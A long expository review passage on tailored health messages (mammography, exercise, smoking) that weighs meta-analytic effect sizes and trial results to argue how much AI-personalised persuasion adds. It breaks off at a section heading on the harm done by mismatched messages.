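# What the small effects of tailored health messages say about AI-personalised persuasion and its harms

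## What tailored messages are, and the argument from their small effects

Tailored health communication means writing a health message for a particular person, using information about that person. Researchers at universities, health care organisations and government agencies developed it during the 1990s, when computers could assemble a different letter or booklet for every recipient. They have since used it to encourage people to stop smoking, eat less fat, exercise and attend cancer screening. In trials, tailored messages tend to do a little better than the comparison messages or usual care.

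Large language models, AI systems that write text and hold conversations, can also tailor their words to a reader. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang note in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) that commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude store information about a user's background and adapt their answers to it. One worry is that this information could make a model unusually good at changing the user's mind. The health trials are relevant to this worry because they measured the results of decades of attempts by people to tailor messages to individuals. If the gains were small there, they might be small for AI systems too.

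### Three letters about breast screening

Suppose a clinic wants more women to have mammograms, the X-rays that can find breast cancer early. It could send every woman on its list the same letter, explaining what a mammogram is and how to book one. This is a generic message. It could instead send every woman over 50 the same letter, explaining that the risk of breast cancer rises with age. Fitting a message to a group in this way is called targeting.

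The clinic could also ask each woman what keeps her away. Helen Marsh, an invented 58-year-old patient, answers that she is afraid of the pain. In its letter to her, the clinic explains that the machine presses the breast for only a few seconds per image and that she can ask the radiographer to stop. It leaves out the cost of the examination and the journey to the clinic because they don't trouble her. This is called tailoring, which means fitting a message to one person using information about that person.

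The definition of tailoring in *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kreuter, Strecher and Glassman, 1999) requires the writer to assess the individual first and then base the content on that assessment. Printing Helen's name at the top of the generic letter would not qualify. Kreuter and colleagues compare that device to the mass mailings that tell a named person he may already have won $2,500,000. They argue that a name, an age or a race reveals little about the beliefs and habits that shape a person's decisions about health.

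Researchers do not always keep to these distinctions. *Cost-effectiveness of a tailored intervention designed to increase breast cancer screening* reports a trial among women who were not attending screening, in which the "tailored" messages came in three versions. Women who already intended to go received practical details. Women with low intentions read about the benefits of a mammogram if they worried a lot about breast cancer, and about what they could lose by missing one if they worried little. This is closer to targeting, since every woman in a group got the same kind of message.

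*Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* (Ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues, 2024) collected 28 definitions of tailoring and 16 of personalisation, some of which contradict each other. AI researchers mostly use "personalisation" for what health researchers call tailoring, with a model writing the messages.

The size of the benefit depends on what the other group in the experiment received, which researchers call the comparison condition. If some women get Helen's kind of letter and others get nothing, the difference between them includes the effect of getting any reminder at all. The gain from tailoring is only how much better the tailored letter does than a good generic letter on the same subject.

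An early experiment came close to measuring this. Skinner, Strecher and Hospers (1994), in *Physicians' recommendations for mammography*, randomly assigned women to receive a tailored or standard letter from their physicians and interviewed them eight months later. Women who received tailored letters were more likely to remember them and had read more of them. Skinner and colleagues also reported that the tailored letters increased screening among Black women and among women with incomes below $26,000. Skinner, Campbell and colleagues (1999), in *How effective is tailored print communication?*, reviewed eight comparisons of tailored print with similar untailored print and found more behaviour change with the tailored version in six.

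### How a tailoring system works

A traditional tailoring system has four parts: a questionnaire, a library of prewritten messages, a set of decision rules and a template for the finished letter. Kreuter and colleagues describe how to build one.

The designers begin by identifying the causes of the behaviour. For mammography, these might include how likely a woman thinks she is to get breast cancer, what she believes about the examination and what stops her from having one. The designers then write questions with a fixed set of answers. Helen's questionnaire might ask what would keep her from having a mammogram and offer a numbered list, with "pain" as answer 3.

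The designers write a passage for each possible answer and store it in the library. In *Decision Support and the Effectiveness of Web-based Delivery and Information Tailoring*, a study of bowel cancer screening, the passages varied with the strength of the participant's answer. Participants whose answers favoured screening received messages that reinforced their view, and the others received messages meant to motivate them.

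The decision rules connect the answers to the library. Helen's rule would be to put the passage about pain in the letter if the barrier is 3. The program runs through all such rules, fills the template and prints the result. If she skips a question, the safest choice is usually a generic passage on the same topic.

Simple rules can produce many different letters from a few messages. Kreuter and colleagues imagine an exercise programme with eight messages about barriers, six about goals, ten about types of exercise, seven about risk and six about benefits. Choosing one from each group gives 8 × 6 × 10 × 7 × 6 = 20,160 possible letters from 37 messages.

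The fixed answers are the main constraint. Designers must know every possible answer in advance, and a long questionnaire puts people off. Kreuter and colleagues give the example of 100 smokers with 15 reasons for wanting to quit, 90 of whom share five of those reasons. A list of only those five would miss the other ten smokers, and a full list would burden everyone.

A language model loosens this constraint at each step. Helen can describe her fear in her own words, or the model can draw on earlier conversations. The model infers what to address from her words, so nobody has to write a rule for her case. Ten Klooster and colleagues use this difference to distinguish tailoring from personalisation. In their usage, tailoring applies if-then rules to general group characteristics, while personalisation inserts a user's details directly or relies on inferences about the individual. The model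 also composes new sentences, so it doesn't need a library, and it can reply if Helen objects that her last mammogram hurt for a day.

The designers lose some control in exchange, because testers can read every passage in a finite library in advance but only a sample of what a model might write. Kreuter and colleagues insist on extensive testing because a system that sent advice about vigorous exercise to someone with a serious heart condition could do real harm.

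Some systems combine the two methods. In their experiment, Yazan and colleagues wrote one set of arguments about an imaginary flood barrier and gave it to every participant. In the personalised conditions, the model explained these arguments with analogies and terms from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

### What a writer can tailor

Helen's letter could differ from the generic one in several ways at once. *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues, 2008) sorts these into three strategies: personalisation, feedback and content matching. It uses "personalisation" narrowly, for signals that a message is meant for its recipient. The table applies this scheme to her letter.

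| Strategy | What the writer does | In Helen's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation: identification | Names the recipient | "Dear Helen Marsh" |
| Personalisation: raised expectation of customisation | Tells the recipient that the message is specially for her | "We wrote this letter for you, using your answers" |
| Personalisation: contextualisation | Sets the message in a context that means something to her | Appointment times that fit around her early shifts as a bus driver |
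| Feedback: descriptive | Reports what she disclosed | "You told us that you are afraid of the pain" |
| Feedback: comparative | Sets her answers beside other people's | "Many women we asked have the same fear" |
| Feedback: evaluative | Judges her answers | "Four years since your last mammogram is too long" |
| Content matching | Addresses the belief or skill that matters most for her decision | The explanation of how long the pressure lasts and how to stop it |

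Personalisation mostly aims to make Helen pay attention, whereas feedback and content matching aim more directly at the beliefs behind her decision. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention summarised these strategies for health communicators in *Understanding the utility and application of tailoring messages about health* (2009), which repeats the suggestion that messages may work best when they combine all three.

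An AI model that rewrites the same argument for a nurse and for a farmer is contextualising, while one that identifies the nurse's objection and answers it is matching content. A disappointing result in an AI experiment on one method is weak evidence about the other.

### How researchers measure the effect

Trials report results on several scales, the simplest of which is the percentage point. If 40 per cent of women sent a generic letter attend screening and 43 per cent of those sent a tailored letter do, the difference is three percentage points. Opinion studies use the same term for one step on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement.

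The standardised effect size, written *d*, lets researchers compare trials that measured different things. It is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around the average. If people's daily vegetable intake has a standard deviation of two portions and a tailored leaflet adds 0.3 of a portion, *d* is 0.15. A variant, *g*, corrects for small samples. By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small effect.

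The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1. In a trial it expresses how closely the outcome goes with the message that people received, and 0 means no relation. Noar, Benac and Harris (2007), in *Does tailoring matter?*, combined 57 studies of tailored print with 58,454 participants and found an average *r* of .074. For two groups of equal size the conversion is

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.148 / 0.997 ≈ 0.15.

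The same correlation can also be expressed as a difference in success rates. If two groups are the same size and half of all participants change their behaviour, a correlation of *r* corresponds to success rates of 50 per cent minus and plus half of *r*. With *r* = .074, that gives 46.3 per cent in the comparison group and 53.7 per cent in the tailored group. These percentages illustrate the size of the effect under those assumptions and were not observed in the trials. Not all of the difference is a gain from tailoring, since the result depended partly on the comparison condition.

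Studies with a yes-or-no outcome often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the split above, the odds are about 1.16 with tailoring and 0.86 without, so the odds ratio is about 1.35. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The same odds ratio can change a rate by different amounts, depending on the starting rate. An odds ratio of 1.35 raises a rate of 50 per cent by about seven percentage points, but a rate of 5 per cent by less than two.

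### The argument in four premises

The step from small effects in health to small effects in AI persuasion rests on four premises.

1. Tailoring adds little to a good generic message.
2. The reason is that people differ little in which message moves them, and not that researchers tailored badly.
3. A language model that personalises is doing the same kind of thing as a health tailoring system, and will get the same kind of result.
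4. The harm that people fear from such models depends on the gain from tailoring.

Trials can test premise 1 directly if they use a good generic message for comparison. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which is harder to test, because it treats past results as an upper limit. If the clinic's rules often picked the wrong passage, the small gain would reflect those rules, and a better system could do more. But if Helen and a neighbour who has no fear of pain would each respond about equally well to either letter, no amount of information about the two women would help much. Statisticians use the term heterogeneity for how much the effect of a given message differs from person to person.

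Kreuter and colleagues recognised that tailoring is useful only when people's needs vary. They point out that nobody orders made-to-measure athletic socks, because one or two sizes fit most people well enough. To show that health messages are different, they applied their tailoring rules to 190 smokers' questionnaire answers and found that 186 would have received a unique combination of messages. This shows that the smokers' answers varied, but smokers can give very different answers and still respond to the same leaflet in much the same way.

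Smit, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Tailored health communication in a digital world*, take the small effects as a sign that tailoring could improve, and have tried tailoring the medium and style of a message as well as its content. Jensen, King and colleagues (2012), in *Why are Tailored Messages More Effective?*, observed that past research had not explained why tailoring works. Without that explanation, it is hard to say how much tailoring could improve.

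Premise 3 depends on how much the differences between a letter and a model matter. A model can use every strategy in the Hawkins scheme, but unlike a letter it can also ask questions, answer objections and adjust as it goes. Some AI experiments have found a benefit from personalisation and others have found none.

Premise 4 concerns harm, and it could be false even if the other three were true. If most people would believe the false claim that mammograms are useless, a chatbot could harm Helen by convincing her of it, even with no information about her.

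If all four premises held, personal information would make a model only slightly more persuasive, by about as much as health researchers have measured. The harms people fear from personalised persuasion would also be limited. Keeping personal data away from models might still be worthwhile for privacy, but it would do little to make them less persuasive.

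## How much tailoring adds to a health message

The first premise, that tailoring adds little to a good generic message, is about the difference in effect between a tailored message and a generic one. Suppose that 30 per cent of the women on the clinic's list would book a mammogram without any letter, 36 per cent after the generic letter and 38 per cent after a tailored one. A trial comparing the tailored letter with no letter would find a difference of eight percentage points, but only two of those points would come from tailoring.

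Several teams have combined the real trials in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones. Many of these averages include both kinds of trial.

### The averages

Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi (2010), in *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change*, combined the results of 88 programmes that encouraged people to stop smoking, exercise, eat better or have regular mammograms. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA*, a review that summarises their work, puts the total number of participants at 106,243. It reports that 56 per cent of women in the tailored groups kept up with mammography, compared with 50 per cent in the control groups.

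*Tailored interventions to promote mammography screening* (2007) covers 28 studies of the same behaviour and reports an odds ratio of 1.42. The programmes that did best included a physician's recommendation, which might persuade women whether or not the rest of the message was tailored to them. The effect was also larger in studies that counted a single recent mammogram than in those that required regular ones.

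Another meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* (Hao, Goetze and colleagues, 2023), covered 40 studies of web-based programmes for people who had, or were at risk of, long-term conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. It calculated separate averages for trials that compared tailoring with a generic message and trials that compared it with no message.

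To compare these results, it helps to put them on one scale. A standard formula converts an odds ratio to *d* by treating a yes-or-no outcome as a cut-off on an underlying continuous scale:

*d* ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π.

For an odds ratio of 1.42, this gives 0.351 × 0.551 ≈ 0.19.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Participants | Comparison condition | Reported result | As *d* or *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
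| *Does tailoring matter?* (print) | 57 | 58,454 | Several types, one average | *r* = .074 | 0.15 |
| *Tailored interventions to promote mammography screening* | 28 | – | One average | Odds ratio 1.42 | 0.19 |
| Krebs and colleagues (mammography result) | 88 in all | 106,243 in all | Later reviews disagree | 56% against 50% | 0.13 |
| Web-based programmes | 40 | 20,180 | Non-tailored controls | *d* = .139 | 0.14 |
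| Hao and colleagues | 9 | 3,992 | Generic message | *g* = 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Hao and colleagues | 10 | 3,136 | No message | *g* = 0.29 | 0.29 |

Apart from the comparison with no message, the average effects range from 0.13 to 0.19. These are small by convention, but Hao and colleagues point out that exercise programmes led by physiotherapists have an effect of about 0.15.

How long the effects last is less clear. Krebs and colleagues found that they shrank after the programmes ended, although they lasted better in programmes that reassessed people and updated their messages than in those based on a single assessment. The web-based studies showed no such decline, with an average effect of 0.16 at follow-up, but only 21 of the 40 studies contributed to that figure, so the two averages describe different sets of programmes.

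### What the comparison group received

Reviewers sometimes disagree about what a comparison group received. The Little Haiti review describes the control groups in Krebs and colleagues' meta-analysis as non-tailored comparison groups. *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease*, a review of earlier reviews, lists the same meta-analysis under non-active controls. The six-point difference in mammography looks like a gain from tailoring if the first description is right, but much of it could come simply from contacting women if the second is.

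Effects are larger when the comparison group receives no active intervention. The review of reviews also describes a meta-analysis of 34 trials of computer programmes to reduce drinking and smoking. The average effect was 0.22 when the comparison group received only attention or a placebo, and 0.10 when it received an active alternative. *Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Tailored Interventions over Time* (2008), a conference abstract covering 81 studies, reports an initial *d* of 0.41 for tailored print compared with no treatment. That is well over twice the average for tailored print in the table.

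The two averages from Hao and colleagues show the same pattern, with an effect of 0.16 for tailored messages compared with generic ones and 0.29 compared with no message. The difference of 0.13 is not a reliable estimate of what a generic message achieves, because the averages come from mostly different trials with different patients, and neither is precise. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 0.07 to 0.25 for the comparison with generic messages and from 0.12 to 0.46 for the comparison with none.

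One American trial of inactive heart patients contributed to both averages. In that trial, tailored messages beat generic ones by 0.40 and beat sending no messages by 0.34, so the generic messages apparently did no good. The 0.40 is therefore weak evidence of how much tailoring would add to a good generic message.

The contrast is even sharper in an older review, *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* (Latimer, Brawley and Bassett, 2010). It found 12 studies of tailored messages for healthy adults, all tailored to a person's "stage of change", meaning how ready they were to exercise, from having no intention of starting to having kept it up for six months. Tailored messages did significantly better in all six studies that compared them with no message about exercise, but in only one of the six that compared them with a generic message about exercise.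 Three of the other five showed a trend in favour of tailoring or an advantage for some participants.

Latimer and colleagues suggest that some of the generic messages happened to fit many of the people who received them. Many of these messages suited people who were already active, and in most of the studies about 40 per cent of participants were active.

Counting significant results also makes a small gain look like no gain. By the usual standards, a trial with two equal groups needs about 2 × (2.8 / *d*)² people in each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. That is about 190 people per group for an effect of 0.29, but more than 600 for an effect of 0.16. None of the nine comparisons with generic messages in Hao and colleagues' meta-analysis had that many. Only three of the nine were individually significant, although their average effect was significant. One significant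 result in six is therefore compatible with a small but real gain.

Other reviews also found limited benefits from tailoring. *The Efficacy of Tailored Interventions* (Ryan and Lauver, 2002) compared tailored with standard information in 20 studies and found tailoring more effective in half of them, with equivocal results in the rest. Participants preferred the tailored material and remembered more of it, so readers can like a message better without acting on it more. The 2011 review *Efficacy of tailored-print interventions to promote physical activity* found little advantage for tailored print over the more rigorous comparison treatments.

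In some areas, few studies have directly compared tailored messages with generic ones. Gibson, Tamrat and Mehl (2018), in *The State of Digital Interventions for Demand Generation*, collected 118 trials of text and voice messages in low- and middle-income countries. Most compared a group that received the messages with one that received usual care or served as a control. Gibson and colleagues observe that many researchers designed their programmes assuming that tailoring was beneficial, but very few measured what it added. *Digital interventions in medication adherence*, a 2025 review, reports that no study had directly compared tailored with generic messages for getting people to take their medicines.

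*The Effect of Text Message-Based mHealth Interventions on Physical Activity*, a 2024 meta-analysis, measures the effect of text-message programmes in general, not what tailoring adds to them. It found a *d* of 0.14 for physical activity and no detectable effect on weight. If a whole programme of messages has so little effect, a small improvement in the messages would be hard to detect in a trial.

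### Trials in which tailoring did not help

*The Impact of SMS-Based Interventions on VMMC Uptake in Lusaka Province, Zambia* (Leiby, Connor and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of text messages intended to persuade young men to be circumcised, which reduces a man's risk of catching HIV from a woman by around 60 per cent. The researchers enrolled 2,312 subscribers to a text-message counselling service and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received 21 standard messages over six months. Another received 21 messages chosen to suit each man's stated intention. Men with no plans to be circumcised got mainly simple information, while those who meant to go soon got practical details. The control group received neither set of messages but could still text a counsellor.

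After six months, 12.6 per cent of the tailored group said they had been circumcised, compared with 11.6 per cent of the standard group and 10.4 per cent of the controls. Neither campaign differed significantly from the control. The messages did get the men's attention, since 74 per cent of those who received a campaign texted a counsellor, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Men with the same intention received the same kind of message, so the tailored campaign was closer to targeting than to individual tailoring.

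Gibson and colleagues describe a similar result from Iran, where people with type 2 diabetes received tailored texts, untailored texts or neither. The groups did not differ in haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months.

In *Effectiveness of a tailored communication intervention to improve physical activity*, a 2024 trial, patients with high blood pressure received tailored printed messages, untailored ones or none. Those who received tailored messages became more active over 12 months, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Improvement within one group is weak evidence for tailoring, because people who join an exercise study may become more active whatever they read.

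Tailoring can also backfire. *Empowering Patients Using Smart Mobile Health Platforms* (Ghose, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment with 1,070 diabetes patients, run with a company in Asia that makes an app for managing the disease. Some of the patients who used the app also received text messages, either generic or based on their own health data. The research firm Advisory Board gives an example of each in *The personalization enigma, and why technology still comes up short*. The generic text said that regular moderate exercise helps to control blood glucose. The personalised one addressed the patient by name, told him that he had not exercised the day before and instructed him to take a 45-minute walk.

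Ghose and colleagues report that generic texts reduced blood glucose the most, by 18.2 per cent more than personalised texts and 7.9 per cent more than no texts. These figures imply that patients who received personalised texts did about 9 per cent worse than those who received none. Advisory Board adds that patients who received personalised texts walked 41 per cent fewer steps a day than those who received generic ones, and that some found the messages intrusive or felt judged. However, the personalised texts did more to encourage patients to consult doctors remotely instead of in person.

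This trial is weaker evidence about a letter like Helen's, because the generic text gave information while the personalised one reproached the patient and told them what to do. A tailored text that offered help with whatever had kept the patient at home might have done better. The trial still shows that accurate personal information can make a message worse if the writer uses it badly.

A newer trial, reported in *Efficacy of a Mobile Phone–Based Life-Skills Training Program for Addiction Prevention* (Haug, Boumparis and colleagues, 2026), tested whether more tailoring is better than less. It used SmartCoach, a Swiss programme that sends teenagers individually tailored texts about stress, social pressure and drugs. In an earlier trial, participants were less likely than a control group to smoke or use cannabis 18 months later. But teenagers whose families came from countries where German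 is not spoken tended to use the programme less. The researchers interviewed participants and built a new version, which gave this group shorter videos and material about family conflict and adapting to a new culture. Everyone who received the new version also got simpler language, extra reminders and more time for group challenges.

The team randomly assigned school classes with 890 participating students to the old or the new version. Students completed an average of 12.6 of the 38 activities with the new version and 12.5 with the old one. Six months after the start, the groups did not differ significantly in alcohol, nicotine or cannabis use. Haug and colleagues note that the two versions were fairly similar and that few students of this age use these substances, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. Both groups received tailored texts, so the trial tested the effect of finer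 tailoring and did not measure how much the original tailoring contributed.

Some trials have found large effects. In a Japanese trial of breast screening reminders, *Cost-effectiveness of a tailored intervention designed to increase breast cancer screening*, 19.9 per cent of the women who received a matched reminder had a mammogram, compared with 5.8 per cent of those who received an untailored one. The odds ratio was 4.02, or a *d* of about 0.77. The reminders came in only three versions, so if matching produced this difference, rough matching was enough. The writing may also have mattered, because researchers who have studied what keeps women from screening will probably write a more persuasive letter than a routine reminder, even if they send everyone the same one. To isolate the gain from tailoring, researchers have to put as much work into the generic message as into the tailored one.

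### Bias and variation in the averages

The average across published trials can overstate the effect if journals publish successful trials more readily than unsuccessful ones. This publication bias affects small trials most, because their results vary more by chance and the published ones may be those that happened to come out well. One sign of it is that small trials show larger effects than big ones.

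Hao and colleagues' comparison with generic messages shows some sign of this. The smallest study, with 139 participants, found an effect of 0.53. The three largest, with about 700 to 900 participants each, found effects of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.11, none of them significant. Hao and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of publication bias, but one of their statistical tests found a link between small studies and large effects. They also used trim and fill, which estimates what the average would be if missing studies were added. It lowered the average of 0.16 to about 0.14 and the average of 0.29 to about 0.23, assuming that the paper swapped the labels on these two results, as the figures suggest. With no more than ten studies in each group, such tests have little power to confirm or rule out publication bias.

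Self-reported outcomes are a separate problem, because people who have received months of advice about exercise may overstate how much they exercise. Tailored messages might encourage this more than generic ones, because they remind readers that someone has taken an interest in their answers. In Hao and colleagues' comparison of tailored with generic messages, studies that relied on questionnaires found an average effect of 0.20. Studies that used devices such as pedometers found 0.12, which was not significantly different from zero. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction that over-reporting would produce. All 12 studies in Latimer and colleagues' review relied on self-report.

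The Zambian trial shows how unreliable such reports can be. Over the six months, 441 men said at some point that they had been circumcised, but only 190 of them never contradicted this in a later survey. Leiby and colleagues could match just 24 of those 190 reports to clinic records, though the records were incomplete and many of the others may have been true. The choice of measure also changed which campaign came out ahead. The tailored group had the higher rate of self-reported circumcision, at 12.6 per cent against 11.6 per cent for the standard group, but the lower rate of verified operations, at 1.1 per cent against 1.8 per cent.

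Self-report might also help explain why tailoring appears to work better for some behaviours than others. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* cites an earlier count in which tailoring had significant effects in 20 of 26 nutrition studies but only 3 of 11 studies of physical activity. Diet may be easier to influence than physical activity, but it is also harder to measure without asking people what they ate.

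An average can also hide real differences between studies, which meta-analysts call heterogeneity. This is distinct from differences in how people respond to the same message. Hao and colleagues estimated that about half of the variation among the nine results (49 per cent) reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The underlying effects had a standard deviation of about 0.1. If they follow a bell curve around 0.16, about 95 per cent of similar programmes would have true effects between roughly −0.04 and 0.36. The best programmes would then have about twice the average effect, while a few would do slightly worse than a generic message.

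Hao and colleagues included trials that combined tailored messages with rehabilitation or self-management programmes, so some of the measured gain may have come from those programmes rather than the tailoring. Poorly chosen messages would instead make tailoring look less useful than it could be.

### How large the gain is

On average, tailored health messages have changed behaviour slightly more than generic messages on the same subject. The best direct estimate is 0.16 standard deviations for physical activity, and correcting for publication bias and self-report would probably lower it. If activity follows a bell curve in both groups, an effect of 0.16 means that a randomly chosen person from the tailored group would be more active than a randomly chosen person from the generic group about 54 or 55 per cent of the time.

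Premise 1 is therefore well supported for the average programme that health researchers have tested. It is less well supported as a claim about every programme, because the Japanese reminders did far better than average and the diabetes texts did worse than nothing. The direct evidence also comes mainly from studies of exercise, and from messages that people wrote in advance and a computer selected.

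## Why tailoring adds so little

The small gain from tailoring has several possible explanations, and only some of them support premise 2, which attributes it to the readers rather than to poor tailoring. The explanations also differ in how much more a better-informed persuader could gain.

### Generic messages that fit by chance

A generic letter that happens to explain how to stop the X-ray machine would suit Helen about as well as one written for her. In *Understanding How People Process Health Information*, Kreuter, Bull and colleagues randomly assigned 198 overweight adults to receive weight-loss material tailored to them, an American Heart Association brochure, or the brochure's content laid out to look tailored. The tailored material produced more positive thoughts.

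The researchers then compared the tailored material with generic material that suited its reader by luck. They rated how well the content matched each recipient's behaviour as a good, moderate or poor fit, and recorded what people thought, felt and did immediately and a month later. On several of these measures, generic material with a good fit did as well as tailored material or better. Generic material with a moderate or poor fit consistently did worse than both. *Tailored and Targeted Health Communication* (2003) concludes that tailoring is a proven way to make information relevant, but that in many circumstances it may not be the best way.

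The trial randomly assigned people to the materials, but not to whether the brochure fit them. People whose habits already matched its advice may have been easier to help. The groups sorted by fit were also small, so the trial could easily have missed a modest advantage for tailoring over a well-fitting brochure.

Even so, the average effect could be small largely because the generic messages happened to suit many of the people who received them. In most of the studies that Latimer and colleagues reviewed, about 40 per cent of participants were active. Suppose the generic messages already suited those people. If tailoring did nothing for them and raised activity by 0.25 standard deviations among the others, the average gain would be 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, close to what the trials found.

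This explanation only partly supports premise 2. People responded differently to the same text depending on how well it fit them. But a better-informed persuader has little to offer readers whom the generic text already suits, and existing tailoring systems can reach many of the others. Such a persuader has more to gain in a varied population, where any single text suits fewer people.

### Attention

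Tailoring may also work by getting people to read. The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980, explains why this would help some readers and not others. People who have both the motivation and the ability "elaborate" on a message, meaning they think through its arguments and relate them to what they already know. Strong arguments then persuade them, and weak ones put them off. Petty and Cacioppo called this the central route. People who lack the motivation or the ability take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as whether the writer seems to be an expert.

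In one of their experiments, students considered a proposal to require an extra exam for graduation. Some believed the rule would apply to them, and others believed it would start years after they had left. Argument quality mattered more to the students who expected to take the exam, while the source's expertise mattered more to the others.

A tailored letter can increase a reader's motivation by showing that it concerns her. The early review by Skinner and colleagues found that people consistently read and remembered tailored print better than untailored print, and saw it as more relevant or credible. But if tailoring adds only attention, it should do little for people who would have read the generic letter carefully anyway, as volunteers in a health trial may often do.

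*Characterizing Periodic Messaging Interventions Across Health Behaviors and Media*, a review of 55 studies, describes a trial that fits this account. Tailored materials about fruit and vegetables had no additional effect when people received one mailing, but did when they received four. People were also more likely to read and remember the tailored materials. One possible reason is that almost anyone will look at a first leaflet, but people will read a fourth only if it interests them. In another study from the review, people who read more of their tailored newsletters increased their fruit and vegetable consumption more. This is weaker evidence, since people keen to change their diet would probably have read more of any newsletter.

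Attention can also work against the persuader, because careful readers notice weak arguments and think of objections. Readers also differ in how they react to tailoring. In *Does locus of control moderate the effects of tailored health education materials?*, Holt, Clark and colleagues studied how 198 overweight people responded to tailored and untailored weight-loss materials. The responses depended on how much control people believed they had over their weight.

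A persuader who knows more about Helen might stop her from throwing the letter away. Once she is reading closely, more personal detail would not make the letter more persuasive by getting her to read it. Better arguments would help, but they might work just as well on her neighbours.

### The belief that a message is personal

A trial that compares a tailored letter with a generic one changes both the content and how personal the letter looks. Researchers separate the two with placebo tailoring, in which people get a text that appears to be written for them but gives everyone the same advice.

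In one such experiment, 240 adult smokers received a standard booklet, a slightly personalised one or an extensively personalised one. The content about smoking was identical in all three. Smokers rated the booklet more highly the more personal it appeared, and their readiness to quit trended in the same direction.

Webb (2005), in *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?*, followed this up by varying both the personalisation of the booklet and what smokers expected of it. Some smokers first did a brief exercise designed to raise their expectations of tailored materials. Smokers given personalised booklets rated the content higher, were readier to quit and made more progress towards quitting than those given standard ones. Raising expectations also improved the ratings and readiness to quit. Smokers can make progress towards quitting and still be far from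 giving up cigarettes, so these results are better evidence of effects on motivation than on health.

Other trials indicate that content matters too. In the weight-loss trial, the brochure that only looked tailored did not produce the same positive thoughts as the tailored material. In *Effects of tailored, personalized and general health messages on physical activity*, Bull, Kreuter and Scharff assigned 272 primary care patients to tailored messages, personalised messages, general messages or usual care. Patients who received tailored messages were more likely than those in any other group to increase the physical activity in their daily routines.

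Seeming personal therefore probably accounts for some of the measured gain, so choosing the right content contributes less than the trial averages suggest. A persuader could gain somewhat more by making a message seem more personal than a printed booklet can. A model that recalls what Helen told it last month gives her good reason to think that its answer is meant for her. But the effect doesn't require much personal information, since researchers produced it in the smoking experiments by giving everyone the same advice. It may also weaken if every message claims to be personal, and some diabetes patients in the trial by Ghose and colleagues found messages based on their data intrusive.

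### Tailoring that was too shallow

If tailoring adds little because health researchers used too little information, deeper tailoring should work better. Strecher and colleagues tested this in a trial of 1,866 smokers from two American health care organisations (*Web-based smoking-cessation programs*, 2008). All the smokers were seriously considering quitting and received nicotine patches for ten weeks (*Project Quit*).

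The researchers varied five factors in an online programme to help smokers quit. Three were how closely the programme tailored a success story, messages about what quitting would bring, and messages about confidence in being able to quit. The fourth was how personal the source of the advice was, and the fifth was whether smokers received everything at once or over five weeks. Each factor had two settings, which made 32 combinations possible. The researchers used 16 of them, in a design that let them estimate the effect of each factor without running a separate trial for each.

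Six months after the quit date, the researchers asked people whether they had smoked in the previous seven days. The closely tailored success story and the more personal source did most to increase the number who had not. Smokers who received more of the closely tailored parts were also more likely to quit. Closer tailoring can therefore help, although it had no detectable benefit in SmartCoach, the Swiss programme for teenagers.

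### Tailoring to the wrong traits

Researchers may also have tailored to the wrong things. A typical health programme looks for a mistaken or missing belief and tries to correct it. Someone who doubts that sunscreen matters receives an argument about health. If she cares more about how her skin looks, an argument about appearance might persuade her more. Fitting a message to people's goals, values or other motives is called motivational matching.

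Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, combined 702 experimental tests of matching messages to people's motivations, with 206,482 participants. The average effect was *r* = .20 (*d* of about 0.40). That is large for a choice about how to write a message. The typical average was about *r* = .10 across 1,149 studies of 30 other such choices, including whether to tell a story and whether to stress gains or losses.

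The size of the effect depended on what researchers compared the matched message with.

| Comparison message | Average *r* | As *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the reader's motives | .30 | 0.63 |
| Mismatched, but unclear whether it conflicts | .28 | 0.58 |
| Has no bearing on the reader's motives | .19 | 0.39 |
| Generic | .17 | 0.35 |
| Mixes appeals to different motives | .17 | 0.35 |
| Matched, but less closely | .16 | 0.32 |

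The advantage over a generic message, 0.35, is about twice the gain from tailoring in the exercise trials. However, most of the results concern attitudes and intentions. The average was *r* = .08 for self-reported behaviour, almost the same as for tailored print in *Does tailoring matter?*, and .18 for behaviour that researchers observed directly. The effects were smaller for health than for consumer products, fell below .10 among patients and people at risk of disease, and declined over time. Trials with smokers, whose behaviour is particularly hard to change, supplied much of the evidence behind many of the smaller averages.

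Some of the matching also required no knowledge of the reader. An advertiser can stress social benefits when selling greeting cards and practical ones when selling air conditioners, and show everyone the same advertisement. Experimenters can prompt a motive and then show a message that appeals to it. Matching to a product or situation had an average effect of .22, compared with .17 for matching to the person.

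Knowing the person more exactly made little difference. The average effect was .17 when researchers measured people's motives and .14 when they inferred them from group membership, such as nationality, and the gap was not statistically significant. This comparison is between different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues note that measuring tended to work better in the few studies that tested both methods side by side.

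The results also varied so widely that the *r* expected from a new test ranges from about −.38 to .66. Some matched messages will therefore do much better than average and others will backfire. A persuader who could tell in advance which messages would work might beat the average by a wide margin, but the meta-analysis identifies only some of the conditions that matter.

### The harm done by mismatches

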